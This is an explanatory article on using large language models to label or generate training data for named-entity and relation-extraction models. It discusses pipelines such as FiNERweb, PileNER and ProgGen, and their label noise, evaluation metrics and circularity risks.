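# Training information extraction models on data generated by language models: methods, label noise and circularity

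## Information extraction and why models now write its training data

Information extraction is the task of turning text into structured records. For example, a hospital may want the age of every brain haemorrhage mentioned in its head-scan reports, or a newspaper archive may want the people and companies in its articles and the links between them. Most current systems learn from sentences paired with the records a careful reader would draw from them. People used to produce these examples, but since about 2021 researchers have increasingly had large language models label or write them, and have then trained smaller extraction models on the result.

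### Entities, relations and schemas

Named-entity recognition (NER) means finding the spans of text that name things and giving each span a type, such as person or organisation. Relation extraction (RE) means finding the relations a text states between entities. Researchers write each fact as a triple (subject, relation, object). Given the sentence "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich in March", an NER system should return a person (Maria Lopez), an organisation (Siemens) and a location (Munich), and an RE system might return the triple (Maria Lopez, employer, Siemens).

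Many RE benchmarks test an easier task than extracting relations from raw text. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) compare small and large models on nine RE datasets. They point out that in the standard setup, two entities in a sentence are already marked and the model only has to choose the relation between them. A system that works on raw text must also find the entities and reject the many pairs that have no relevant relation. Several datasets do include a "no relation" class for such pairs. In TACRED, a widely used benchmark with 41 relation types, this class makes up 78.6% of the examples.

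A project's schema is the list of types and relations it is meant to extract. Schemas vary widely in size. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 30 human-labelled datasets in 22 languages that uses only three types: person, location and organisation. Re-DocRED, another of the RE benchmarks, has 96 relations.

Even with a schema, annotators must decide how to label a given sentence. "White House" refers to an organisation in "The White House announced a new policy" but to a place in "the meeting was held at the White House". Projects therefore write annotation guidelines, which define what counts as an entity, where its span begins and ends, and what to do in unclear cases. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) explains that domain experts need guidelines too, because people with the same knowledge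 still mark the same text differently. Usually, several annotators first label the same few documents in a pilot phase, measure their agreement, and revise the rules until it is good enough. Some of the rules are hard to guess. For example, Universal NER requires annotators to mark geopolitical entities as organisations, not locations. Agreement can stay low even with guidelines. On the Greek test set, Blevins and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.92 for persons but only 0.49 for organisations, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

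### How labels look to a model

An NER model usually assigns one label to each token, here a word. B marks the first token of an entity, I marks any later token in it, and O marks a token outside any entity.

| Token | Maria | Lopez | joined | Siemens | in | Munich | in | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | O | B-LOC | O | O |

The separate B label shows where a new name starts when two names are adjacent. March gets an O only because this schema has no type for dates. The Romanian legal corpus in Universal NER originally labeled time expressions, but the project dropped those labels when it converted the corpus to its three types.

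Most tokens in ordinary text are labelled O. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) stress this in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* because it makes NER unlike simpler classification tasks. If a labeller overlooks Munich, the word gets an O that looks exactly like the correct O on "joined", and a model trained on that data learns that Munich is not an entity.

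### Precision, recall and F1

To score a set of labels, researchers compare it with gold labels, meaning human labels that they treat as correct. Under the usual strict rule an entity counts as correct only if both its span and its type match. Precision is the share of the marked entities that are correct. Recall is the share of the true entities that the labeller found. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

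F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a labeller marks Maria Lopez as a person and Siemens as an organisation, misses Munich, and marks March as a location. Two of the three marks are right, so precision is 2/3. The labeller found two of the three true entities, so recall is also 2/3, and so is F1. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), a benchmark of NER training sets with real labelling errors, defines the noise share of a set of labels as 100 minus their F1 in percent against a clean version. This labeller's noise share is 33%.

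The harmonic mean of precision and recall is lower than their ordinary average when the two differ. A cautious labeller who marked only Maria Lopez would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5, while the ordinary average would be 0.67.

Scoring by entity is also much harsher than scoring by token. The first labeller put the right label on six of the eight tokens, or 75%. The difference grows over long stretches of text, where nearly every token is labelled O. One set of crowdsourced labels in NoiseBench has an F1 of 92.3% by token and 63.4% by entity.

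The noise share doesn't show which kinds of error the labels contain. If the labeller had found all three entities but marked only "Lopez" for the person, F1 would again have been 2/3, because the clipped name counts as both a wrong mark and a missed entity. Labelling Munich as an organisation would have had the same effect. Researchers commonly sort NER label errors into missing mentions (an entity left out), false positives (a non-entity marked), type errors and boundary errors. Two sets of labels with the same noise share can have very different mixtures of these.

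F1 can be combined across several types or relations in two ways. Micro-F1 pools all items before computing precision and recall, while macro-F1 computes F1 for each class and averages the results. If a test set has 90 persons and 10 locations, a system that finds every person, misses every location and produces no false positives has a micro-F1 of about 0.95 and a macro-F1 of 0.5. In RE, researchers normally leave the "no relation" class out of the average, since a system that always answered "no relation" would be right on nearly four in five TACRED examples without extracting anything.

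### Why labelled text is scarce

Labelling takes a lot of human time. For *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) asked linguists and professional annotators to estimate the time and cost of labelling 12,800 sentences with one of 64 relations. The estimates were about 194 hours, excluding time to prepare the instructions and train the annotators, and between $1,828 and $3,584. Specialist text also requires expert annotators. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), three attending radiologists independently labelled a test set of 100 head-scan reports for the age of any brain haemorrhage, before a round of adjudication. Although the team had deliberately included more reports of haemorrhage than a random sample would contain, only five of the 100 mentioned a subacute one.

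Labels from one project rarely fit the next. To bring an existing Slovenian dataset into Universal NER, annotators had to add 1,383 entities and then correct the converted labels by hand. Even a single term can be labelled differently in different projects. "Adenomatous polyposis coli" names both a disease and a gene. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) says it belongs among the diseases in a corpus built only for diseases, but suggests that experts labelling the same text today would probably mark it as a gene. Language coverage is also patchy. *FINERWEB* (Golde, Haller and Akbik, 2025) notes that one multilingual dataset covers more than 150 languages with only coarse types, while another has over 100 types in just 12 languages.

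Privacy also prevents some owners from sharing their text. Clinical notes routinely contain protected health information, and according to *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), processing them on an outside service depends on institutional review, contractual safeguards and regulatory compliance. The same restrictions apply to labelled data. To protect patient privacy, Mansuri and colleagues have not released their labelled reports, so another hospital with the same question cannot download them.

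### Why train a small model at all

A large language model can extract entities and relations from a prompt alone, which raises the question of why anyone would use it to make training data for a second model. The large model is usually called the generator, because it writes or labels the examples, and the model trained on them is called the student. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis*, a survey by Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), calls them the "annotator" and the "task learner".

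Cost is one reason models now write the training data. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that labelling one report costs $0.0024 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's hosted model, and $0.00016 with a fine-tuned student on the hospital's own hardware. It cost about $6 to label 2,000 training reports and train the student once. They estimate that the student pays for itself at roughly 900 reports a year, but they took its running speed from published benchmarks rather than measuring it, and the figure leaves out the cost of the experiments that led to the final recipe.

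Small models can also be faster. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) examines the removal of protected health information (PHI) from clinical notes and reports timings for 49 notes. GPT-oss-120B took 5.6 minutes on a hosted service, while a local model with 434 million parameters took 45 seconds. However, the study's main finding is that prompting a large model recovered information that the established systems had missed.

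A student can also run inside the hospital, so that private text never leaves it. The student stays fixed once trained, whereas a hosted model can change between releases or disappear, and then the hospital has to validate its system again. Golde and colleagues also object that prompting requires either a separate prompt for each entity type or extra processing to match the model's answers back to positions in the text.

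Small models can perform well when they have suitable training data. In Christou and Tsoumakas's comparison, a tuned model with half a billion parameters averaged a micro-F1 of 0.83 on seven general RE benchmarks, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 given a minimal prompt without examples. However, the small model was trained on existing datasets, which most new projects don't have.

### From hand labels to generated data

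Researchers looked for cheaper ways to label data before language models existed. Expert labelling is the traditional standard, but even expert labels contain errors. The original labels of CoNLL-03, a classic English news dataset, have a noise share of 5.5% on the portion in NoiseBench. Crowdsourcing replaces the expert with many cheaper workers and combines their answers. In one case, 47 crowd workers labelled around 400 CoNLL-03 articles, and taking a simple majority vote over their labels gave a noise share of 36.6%.

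Distant supervision replaces the human labeller with a program that matches text against a knowledge base, a large store of recorded facts, and copies the labels across. For NER, the program marks every name listed in the knowledge base and misses the rest. For RE, it looks for sentences that mention both entities of a known triple. If the knowledge base records Maria Lopez as an employee of Siemens, then "Maria Lopez criticised Siemens" becomes a training example for the employer relation, although the sentence doesn't say that she works there.

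Language models made it possible to label sentences automatically based on what they say. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to label training data for other models on a range of language tasks, and found that reaching the same performance cost 50% to 96% less than with human labels. Language models are now used to make extraction data in three main ways.

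To label existing text, the generator receives a real sentence, such as "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich in March", together with the schema, and returns the entities or triples.

In joint generation, the generator produces a sentence and its labels together, so it needs no existing sentence as input. The prompt might ask for a news item about someone changing jobs, with its people, organisations and places marked.

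Label-first generation starts with a fact, such as the triple (Maria Lopez, employer, Siemens), and has a model write a sentence that expresses it. For the relation "head of government", Ding and colleagues tried both pairs of places and leaders that GPT-3 proposed and pairs from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. GPT-3 wrote the sentences in both cases.

The choice depends partly on what a project has available. Real text resembles what the student model will later process, but the project must be able to collect it and give it to the generator. Invented text avoids most of that difficulty, and Mansuri and colleagues cite a hospital's ability to share synthetic reports as an advantage. A large schema also favours label-first generation, since each prompt can cover one relation without defining all 64.

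All three methods carry two risks. The first is label noise, where the student may learn the generator's mistakes along with its correct labels. In the radiology reports, GPT-4o scored an F1 of only 0.48 on chronic haemorrhages, and the best student trained on its labels scored 0.46. The second is circularity, where such mistakes may go unnoticed because the same model, or one trained on its output, supplies at least two of the data, the check and the test. For example, Google's Gemini both annotated and corrected the final training set for the small extraction model in *GLiNER-Relex* (2026).

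## Labelling existing text with a language model

When a language model labels existing text, the sentences are real and only the labels are generated. Someone still has to choose the text, locate the model's answers in it, and decide what to do when two models disagree. Golde and colleagues documented each of these steps for FiNERweb, a multilingual NER dataset they released in December 2025. The dataset contains about 226,000 web passages in 91 languages and 25 scripts.

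### Choosing the passages

The text comes from FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages. Golde and colleagues kept the 91 languages that also appear in the training data of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that could then serve as a student.

Web pages contain a lot of advertising and many passages with hardly any names, so the team built a filter. They drew 1,000 random passages per language, each up to 256 tokens long, and had both OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemma3-27B rate every passage for its usefulness as NER data. The ratings ranged from 1, for passages with few or ambiguous entities, to 4, for clean text with many different entities and enough context to identify them. The team then trained XLM-RoBERTa, a small model, to predict the ratings by regression so that it could score the rest of the collection.

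The filter separated useful passages (rated 3 or 4) from the others with an F1 of 0.841 when trained on GPT-4o mini's ratings and 0.773 when trained on Gemma's. The team used the GPT-4o mini version because it scored higher and because Gemma rarely gave a 4. Both scores measure how well the filter reproduces a model's ratings, not whether a person would agree with those ratings.

The filter then selected 2,500 passages for each language, at most one per page. A language-identification model rejected English passages, because some foreign-language sites carry English adverts that would have passed the filter.

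The filter seems to select for tidy prose as much as for entities. The paper's example of a poor English passage is a fan's post about a soap opera, which the caption describes as having no named entities even though it mentions Sami, Marlena and Stefano. The passages selected for training a student will contain little writing of this kind. Golde and colleagues did not train a student on unselected passages for comparison, so it's unclear how much the filter helps.

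### Finding the answers in the text

Both models then received each selected passage with an instruction to list all its named entities and give each the most specific type that fits, with no fixed schema. The output is a list of pairs, such as ("Siemens", "company"), without positions, because language models count characters badly. Bogdanov, Constantin and colleagues (2024) asked their generator for names only in *NuNER*, an earlier dataset, for the same reason. Training a student model requires labels on specific tokens, so a program has to find each name in the passage.

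FiNERweb's program applies two rules. First, each name the model lists must appear in the passage exactly as written. If the passage has "Siemens" and the model lists "Siemens AG", the program discards the annotation. Second, the program searches for each name from the position of the last match, so the model must list the names in the order they appear in the text.

An example is the passage "Siemens hired Maria Lopez in Munich. Lopez had left Siemens in 2019." If the model lists Siemens, Maria Lopez, Munich, Lopez, Siemens and 2019 in that order, the program matches each item to the correct mention, including the second "Siemens". If the model instead lists Maria Lopez first, then Siemens, then Munich, the search for Siemens starts after "Maria Lopez" and finds the mention in the second sentence. Munich is now behind the search position, so the program discards it. The first "Siemens" and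 "Munich" both get the label O, although the model had found both the company and the city.

Alignment kept 77.4% of Gemma's annotations. The discarded ones may include invented or reworded names, which the program should drop, but also correct answers given in the wrong order, which are then left unlabelled in the training data. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two rules.

The alternative to the second rule is to mark every occurrence of a listed name. This helps when a model lists a repeated name only once, but it gives every occurrence the same type, even if "Washington" means the president in one place and the city in another. A plain character search would also find "Iran" inside "Iranian". Golde and colleagues reject marking every occurrence in their main text because it produces more annotations than the model made. The algorithm in their appendix does it anyway, so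 anyone reusing the pipeline should check which version the code follows.

### Merging two annotators

Each passage now has two sets of labels, and the team merged them by comparing spans:

- If only one model marked a piece of text, its annotation stays.
- If two spans overlap by less than half, the longer one stays.
- If two spans overlap by at least half, a small embedding model compares the names of the types. When their similarity exceeds 0.75, the program joins them into one label.

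For example, "person" and "human" become "person / human", and one passage in the dataset has NASA labelled as "organization / space agency". The paper gives no rule for spans that overlap heavily but have dissimilar types, such as when one model labels the White House an organisation and the other labels it a building.

Only 31.5% of the annotations matched exactly. The rest were not necessarily wrong, because the models were free to invent types, and "person" against "human" counts as a mismatch. GPT-4o mini used about 28,000 different types and Gemma 134,000. After merging, the team retained 66.3% of GPT-4o mini's annotations and 60.0% of Gemma's, or about 63% overall. GPT-4o mini's share was higher because it tends to mark longer spans, which the second rule favours.

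The merged passages have 25.4 annotations on average, compared with 19.4 from GPT-4o mini alone and 21.5 from Gemma alone, so the merge mainly adds coverage. It does little to remove false positives, because an entity that only one model marked stays in unless it overlaps with a longer span. Keeping only exact matches would have been a stricter check, but it would have discarded most of the data.

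Merging also inflates the number of types. FiNERweb has 235,000 types, but the two models together produced at most 162,000, so more than 70,000 must be joined labels that neither model produced. Golde and colleagues used a third model, Qwen3-235B, to grade a sample of the final annotations, which scored about 4 out of 5.

### How well the students did

To test the data, the team trained student models on English, Swahili and Thai passages and scored them on human-labelled datasets in the same languages. The student models used Binder, an architecture that encodes the text and the entity type names separately and then compares them. The baselines were two versions of GLiNER, a small NER model that takes any list of entity types as input. One was trained on PileNER, an English dataset, and the other on Euro-GLiNER-x, which covers about a dozen European languages.

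| Student and training data | Passages | English | Swahili | Thai | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER-multi, PileNER | 45,900 | 0.601 | 0.642 | 0.578 | 0.607 |
| GLiNER-X-base, Euro-GLiNER-x | 85,200 | 0.671 | 0.764 | 0.431 | 0.622 |
| Binder, one FiNERweb language at a time | 2,500 | 0.585 | 0.680 | 0.532 | 0.600 |
| Binder, all three FiNERweb languages | 7,500 | 0.660 | 0.770 | 0.420 | 0.615 |

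The three-language student's reported average was 0.615 (its three scores average 0.617), against 0.622 for the best baseline, which had 11 times as many passages. This is a good result for so little data, but the students differ from the baselines in architecture as well as training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the labels. On Thai, the baseline that learned from English alone beat both FiNERweb students, and adding English and Swahili to the Thai data lowered the Thai score from 0.532 to 0.420. Golde and colleagues suggest that the ratio of entities to non-entities among the candidate spans differs between the languages, and that the joint model learned the easier languages at the expense of Thai.

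The same team later made a fairer comparison in *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (Golde, Haller and Akbik, 2026), training the same architecture for the same number of steps on each dataset and testing it in eight languages. Their best student had an F1 of 0.529 with PileNER, 0.575 with FiNERweb and 0.612 with Euro-GLiNER-x. FiNERweb was clearly ahead in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and slightly behind in languages with Latin script. Vocabulary may be part of the reason, since training on FiNERweb updates over 94% of the word pieces in XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary, compared with 39% for PileNER. The datasets also differ in size and labelling method, so language coverage may not explain the whole difference.

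The team then trained a student called Otter on FiNERweb for longer. It averaged 0.489 across seven multilingual benchmarks, compared with 0.431 for GLiNER-X-base and 0.543 for Gemma3-27B, one of the two models that had labelled its training data. Otter reaches about 90% of Gemma's score with roughly one ninetieth of the parameters.

### Earlier datasets: PileNER and NuNER

FiNERweb's open-ended prompt goes back to *UniversalNER* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They sampled 50,000 passages from the Pile, a collection of English text from 22 sources, and had GPT-3.5 list every entity with a type of its own choosing. They then removed unreadable output, non-English entities and catch-all types such as "misc". The resulting dataset, PileNER, has 45,889 passages, about 240,000 entities and 13,020 types. Like FiNERweb, it pairs real text with entities and types generated by a model.

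The students were LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained to answer questions about one type at a time. GPT-3.5 had listed only types that it found in a passage, so every training question had an answer, and the students never learned to return nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore added questions about types missing from the list, with an empty answer. When they chose common types more often than rare ones for these questions, the smaller student's average F1 on seven test datasets rose from 31.5 to 53.4. Some of the empty answers may be wrong, because GPT-3.5 can overlook a type that is in the passage or list it under a synonym.

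Both students outperformed their generator, averaging 41.7 and 43.4 over 43 datasets, against 34.9 for GPT-3.5. Part of such a lead can come from one bad result. On the seven datasets above, the smaller student averaged 53.4 and GPT-3.5 averaged 47.5, but GPT-3.5 scored only 5.3 on one of them, a set of film queries. Without that set, the smaller student's lead is less than one point.

Bogdanov and colleagues used the same GPT-3.5 version on a larger scale. They took 1.35 million real sentences from C4, a collection of English web text, and asked the model to label as many entities and concepts as possible. They kept a million sentences, with 4.38 million annotations covering 200,000 types. In a manual check of 100 examples, most of the types made sense, but GPT-3.5 had missed many entities. The model they trained on this data, a 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, is meant as a starting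 point for further training on a few human labels. With 8 to 16 labelled examples per type, it had an F1 of 58.8, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter UniversalNER model.

They also tested whether the choice of text matters. One student learned from 50,000 C4 sentences labelled by GPT-3.5, and another from 50,000 Wikipedia sentences labelled the same way. The two students scored 63.3 and 62.8 with at least eight human examples per type. A third student, trained on Wikipedia sentences with labels taken from page links, scored 57.4. In this test the source of the labels mattered much more than the source of the text. The test doesn't show whether FiNERweb's filter is worthwhile, because Wikipedia is already clean.

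*GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) trained small encoders on PileNER, the same data UniversalNER learned from, without adding new labels. The model scores every span of up to 12 words against every requested type in one pass, whereas UniversalNER generates its answers token by token. The largest version, with 0.3 billion parameters, averaged 60.9 on the seven datasets, compared with 55.6 for the 13-billion-parameter UniversalNER. A student's score therefore depends heavily on its design and is only a rough guide to the quality of its data.

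PileNER's language coverage was a clear limitation. In Bengali, the English-based GLiNER had an F1 of 0.9 out of 100, while a version built on a multilingual encoder reached 25.9 with the same English training data.

### Letting the model write the schema

In PileNER and its successors the types are just names, with no definition that the student could learn from. De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDEX*, had the generator write a schema and guidelines for each document before labelling it. They used about 10,000 real documents from an educational web collection and Llama 3.1 70B as the generator. For each document, the model goes through four steps:

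1. It summarises the key points.
2. It arranges them as structured data, using short spans from the document.
3. It writes a definition of each type and its attributes, in the form of Python classes.
4. It fills these classes with values from the document.

A language model generates the schema, guidelines and labels for real documents. A program then runs each record as code and discards any that fail, for instance because they use an undefined type. This removes malformed records, but not those that run without errors and contain a fact the document doesn't state.

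The GuideX dataset has 28,677 types. Some are sensible, such as "Symptom", while others read like section headings, such as "BenefitsAndChallenges". Training on this data raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 on the usual seven datasets from 30.1 to 37.1, though its score on film queries fell from 40.9 to 31.6. When the model was also trained on human-labelled data, GuideX raised F1 only from 62.8 to 64.2, and the ranges over three runs overlapped. The clearest gains were on fine distinctions. For example, F1 for "scientist", as opposed to "person", rose from 38.4 to 51.2.

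### Mining text for relations

Relations are harder to find in real text, because most sentences don't express any relation in the schema. In *M-BRe*, Li, Dai and Li (2025) searched 4,401 unlabelled sentences for examples of the relations in existing benchmarks such as TACRED. The sentences and their entities are real, and only the relation comes from a language model. They used three Qwen models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

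A single prompt listing all 42 TACRED classes needs only one call per sentence, but the models mixed up the relations. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each class is more accurate but needs 42 calls. M-BRe combines the two approaches. It splits the classes into seven groups, placing similar relations in different groups so that the choices within each group are easy to tell apart. The model picks one candidate from each group, then answers a yes-or-no question about each of the seven. If every answer is no, M-BRe labels the entity pair "no relation". If several are yes, it keeps those for which the model's average token probability is at least 0.99. M-BRe came close to the accuracy of asking about every class and took less than half the time.

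The method still needs some human labels, because the prompts include worked examples for each relation. It also finds few training examples. For TACRED, it found between 411 and 915 in the 4,401 sentences, depending on the model and the grouping. Between two and six relations had no examples, and among the rest, the most common had over 100 times as many as the rarest.

Even so, the mined examples helped when human labels were scarce. Adding examples mined by the smallest Qwen model raised one student model's micro-F1 on TACRED from 5.9 to 20.3 with two human examples per relation, and from 22.1 to 30.1 with eight. Trained on the mined examples alone, the student scored 17.5, which is between its scores with four and eight human examples per relation.

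Mined examples can also hurt performance. On SemEval, a benchmark with 19 relation classes, the same student scored 61.4 with eight human examples per relation. Adding examples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the score to 71.4 when Li and colleagues split the relations into three groups, but lowered it to 45.2 when they used four groups.

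## Generating sentences and entity labels together

In joint generation, developers give a language model only a description of the text they want, a list of entity types and a few examples, and the model writes both the sentences and their labels. This helps when the target entities are rare in real text, but developers then depend on the model for realistic text as well as correct labels.

### The prompt and the reply

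A joint-generation prompt usually gives the model a role, the number and kind of sentences to write, the entity types, an output format and a few labelled examples. A short one might look like this:

```
You write for a business newspaper.
Write 3 sentences about people changing jobs.
Under each one, list its named entities in order, with types.
If it has none, write [].
```

Types
person: an individual's name, without titles such as "Dr"
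organisation: the name of a company, agency or club
location: the name of a country, city or other place

Examples
Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich in March.
[Maria Lopez (person), Siemens (organisation), Munich (location)]
More managers are leaving before they turn fifty.
[]
```

A model might return:

```
Dr Anna Keller will leave Halden Bank to run a start-up in Vienna.
[Dr Anna Keller (person), Halden Bank (organisation), Vienna (location)]
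The CEO of Norvik resigned on Monday after six years.
[CEO (person), Norvik (organisation)]
Aldra Foods has hired Tom Reed as its finance chief.
[Aldra Foods (organisation), Thomas Reed (person)]
```

Each of these made-up sentences has a labelling error. The first label includes "Dr", although the prompt excludes titles. The second label, "CEO", is a job, not a person's name. The third label is "Thomas Reed", but the sentence says "Tom Reed". A simple program can find the third error by searching the sentence for the label. The other two labels pass this check and enter the training data.

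An example with empty brackets shows the model that a sentence may contain no entities. *ProgGen* (Heng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) included one for news and Wikipedia text but not for film and restaurant queries, which almost always contain an entity. Its generation prompt for news listed the entity types without definitions, which were added only in a later correction step.

### Turning the reply into training data

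Heng and colleagues tried four output formats on news text, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the generator. The best student model was trained on data in the format used above, a sentence followed by a list of names and types. The worst format put one token and its B, I or O label on each line. With this format, GPT-3.5 repeated itself and reproduced exact sentences from CoNLL-2003, the benchmark the team wanted to test on, so they dropped it before training a student.

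With the list format, a program converts the reply in three steps:

1. It extracts each sentence and its list by pattern matching. It discards the sentence if the list contains an unknown type, overlapping entities or a name that isn't in the sentence.
2. It splits the sentence into tokens, locates each name and writes the B, I and O labels.
3. It removes duplicates. If the same sentence appears twice with the same labels, one copy stays. If the labels differ, the program drops every copy.

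GPT-3.5 sometimes listed a repeated name only once, or listed names in the wrong order. ProgGen's program, unlike FiNERweb's, puts the names back in order and copies a single label to every occurrence of a name.

Small differences between the generated and target text can also affect scores. The film and restaurant benchmarks are entirely in lower case, and converting the generated queries to lower case raised scores by about 10%.

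Each prompt variant produced 1,800 sentences, and 1,300 to 1,700 of them remained after cleaning. These still included near-duplicates, such as several headlines about President Biden's infrastructure plan.

### What ProgGen varied

ProgGen used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but the paper is still informative because it compares several ways of varying the same prompt. Heng and colleagues used four benchmarks, covering news and Wikipedia text with three entity types each, film queries with 12, and restaurant queries with eight. The prompts included three to seven real examples. For each variant, they trained a small DeBERTa model on the roughly 1,500 generated sentences plus those examples, and tested it on human labels.

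The plain prompt simply asked for sentences of the right kind. The team then tried three additions:

- **Topic and style.** The prompt also specified, for example, a story about education in a human-interest style. GPT-4 proposed which attributes to vary, GPT-3.5 listed values for them, and the researchers removed poor suggestions.
- **Required names.** GPT-3.5 first listed names for each entity type, and each later prompt required a few of them in the sentences. In a second version it made a separate list for each topic, such as people in entertainment news.
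- **Both.** The prompt specified a topic and style along with names that suited the topic.

The table gives the F1 of each student, and of GPT-3.5 when it labelled the test sentences itself from the same examples.

| Prompt | News | Wikipedia | Films | Restaurants | Average | Average after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0 | 75.8 | 64.8 | 58.4 | 67.8 | – |
| Topic and style | 69.2 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 54.7 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
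| Required names | 71.2 | 76.2 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| Required names, listed by topic | 75.6 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Topic, style and names | 73.7 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5 directly, no student | 71.5 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 71.8 | – |

The best student model averaged 72.1, about the same as GPT-3.5's 71.8. It scored much higher than GPT-3.5 on news (77.5 after self-correction, against 71.5) and much lower on restaurants (61.4 against 67.0).

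Requiring names helped most on film queries, where it added eight points. The effect of varying topic and style is less certain than it appears in the table. When Heng and colleagues repeated the plain prompt with three random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.6 points, about as large as the 1.7-point loss from that change. In an earlier run of the whole comparison, varying topic and style raised scores by 2.7 points. Requiring names added about four points in that run, so its benefit is much more consistent.

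### Why names helped more than style

Heng and colleagues suggest that asking for varied topics and styles produces less common kinds of sentence, which GPT-3.5 then labels less accurately. They inspected the data by hand and found that these labels were more often wrong and the errors more varied. In the later correction step on Wikipedia text, GPT-3.5 also changed a larger share of the labels it reviewed when the prompt had varied topic and style (44%) than when the prompt had required names (20%).

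One of the outputs suggests a more specific reason, though the team didn't test it. Asked for human-interest news about education, GPT-3.5 wrote about a "local high school student" who graduated with honours, and labelled "high school student" as a person. Human-interest stories are often about unnamed people, so a model asked for such a story and its named entities may label whatever nouns the story contains. If the prompt also requires a name, the model has a named entity to label.

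Required names also introduce entities that the model wouldn't otherwise have written. The film queries contained about 900 distinct entities with the plain prompt, 940 with varied topics and styles, and 1,500 with required names. The number of distinct entities can't fully explain why required names score higher, because on news, varying topic and style produced more distinct entities than the basic name lists did but scored lower. Some of those extra "entities" were presumably phrases like "high school student".

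The prompts listed the required names without their types. Adding the types lowered F1 by about three points in early tests, probably because GPT-3.5's lists were unreliable. Its list of price expressions for restaurant queries, for instance, included McDonald's and Olive Garden. Some words also change type depending on the sentence, such as "burger", which can be a dish or a cuisine.

### Asking the model to correct its own labels

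In the last step, Heng and colleagues sent some of the labels back to GPT-3.5. The procedure had four parts:

1. They scored each label by the average log-probability that GPT-3.5 had given to the tokens of the name and its type when writing them.
2. They selected labels scoring below −0.02, up to a limit of 20% of all labels. This threshold corresponds to an average token probability of about 98%, so a label didn't have to be very doubtful to qualify.
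3. They grouped the selected labels by type and showed them to GPT-3.5 in their sentences, with written rules and worked examples for that type.
4. GPT-3.5 chose one of four answers for each label. The label could be correct, have the wrong boundary, have the wrong type, or not mark a named entity at all. For a wrong boundary or type, the model also had to supply the right one.

In the example above, this step could shorten "Dr Anna Keller" and delete "CEO". It couldn't add an entity that GPT-3.5 had missed, because it only reviewed existing labels.

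Self-correction raised the average F1 of every variant, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points. It lowered F1 in two of the 16 cases, from 65.0 to 63.5 on film queries with varied topic and style, and from 76.1 to 74.6 on Wikipedia text with varied topic, style and names. In both cases, recall fell by 2.1 points and precision by 1.0, which would be consistent with GPT-3.5 deleting some correct labels. Heng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes changed labels that were right.

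The selection procedure also missed many errors. GPT-3.5 had labelled the word "directed" as a director about 40 times in one dataset, and the procedure selected only six of these. To measure the limits of the correction step, one of the researchers checked 707 selected labels on film queries by hand and found 278 that needed changing. Training on the hand-corrected labels raised F1 from 72.7 to 74.9, and training on GPT-3.5's corrections raised it to 74.1. GPT-3.5 therefore achieved 1.4 of the 2.2 points available from correcting those labels, and a better corrector alone would have added less than a point.

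The correction step also needed more human work than the handful of examples in the prompt suggests. The researchers wrote the rules for each entity type after reading the most doubtful labels. They had no annotation guidelines for the benchmarks, so they inferred the rules from the benchmarks' samples, which a project without an existing benchmark couldn't do. The ambiguous cases they discuss come from the test sets.

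### Invented sentences, wrong labels

ProgGen also includes an experiment that separates the effect of generated sentences from the effect of generated labels. Averaged over the four benchmarks, students scored 84.9 with real sentences and human labels, 71.9 with the same sentences labelled by GPT-3.5, and 71.6 with the best generated dataset for each benchmark. Replacing the human labels lowered the average by 13 points, and replacing the real sentences as well lowered it by only 0.3 more. Scores changed little between 300 and 3,000 generated sentences, so more data didn't close the gap.

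Some of the 13 points come from labeling conventions that no generator could predict. In the restaurant test set, "breakfast" is labeled as opening hours in a query for a breakfast place with valet parking, but as a cuisine in a query for just a breakfast place. A student model trained on consistent labels will get one of the two wrong.

### Newer generators

Stronger models may handle requests about style better. In *Attributes as Textual Genes*, Han, Liu and Huang (2025) tested joint generation for relation extraction. Their plain prompt named and defined a relation and requested a sentence in which two entities have that relation, leaving the model to choose the entities. Also specifying attributes such as writing style improved a student model's micro-F1 in 12 of 16 comparisons across four datasets and four generators. Three of the four drops occurred with GPT-3.5, so ProgGen's disappointing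 result for style may be partly due to its generator. Relation extraction is also easier to label correctly, because the prompt already fixes the relation, whereas in NER every additional noun could be mislabelled.

Han and colleagues did better still by asking the model for a new example that combined the attributes of two dissimilar real ones, with some attributes changed. With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the generator, the average score over the four datasets was about 60 for the plain prompt, 65 with specified attributes and 69 with this method.

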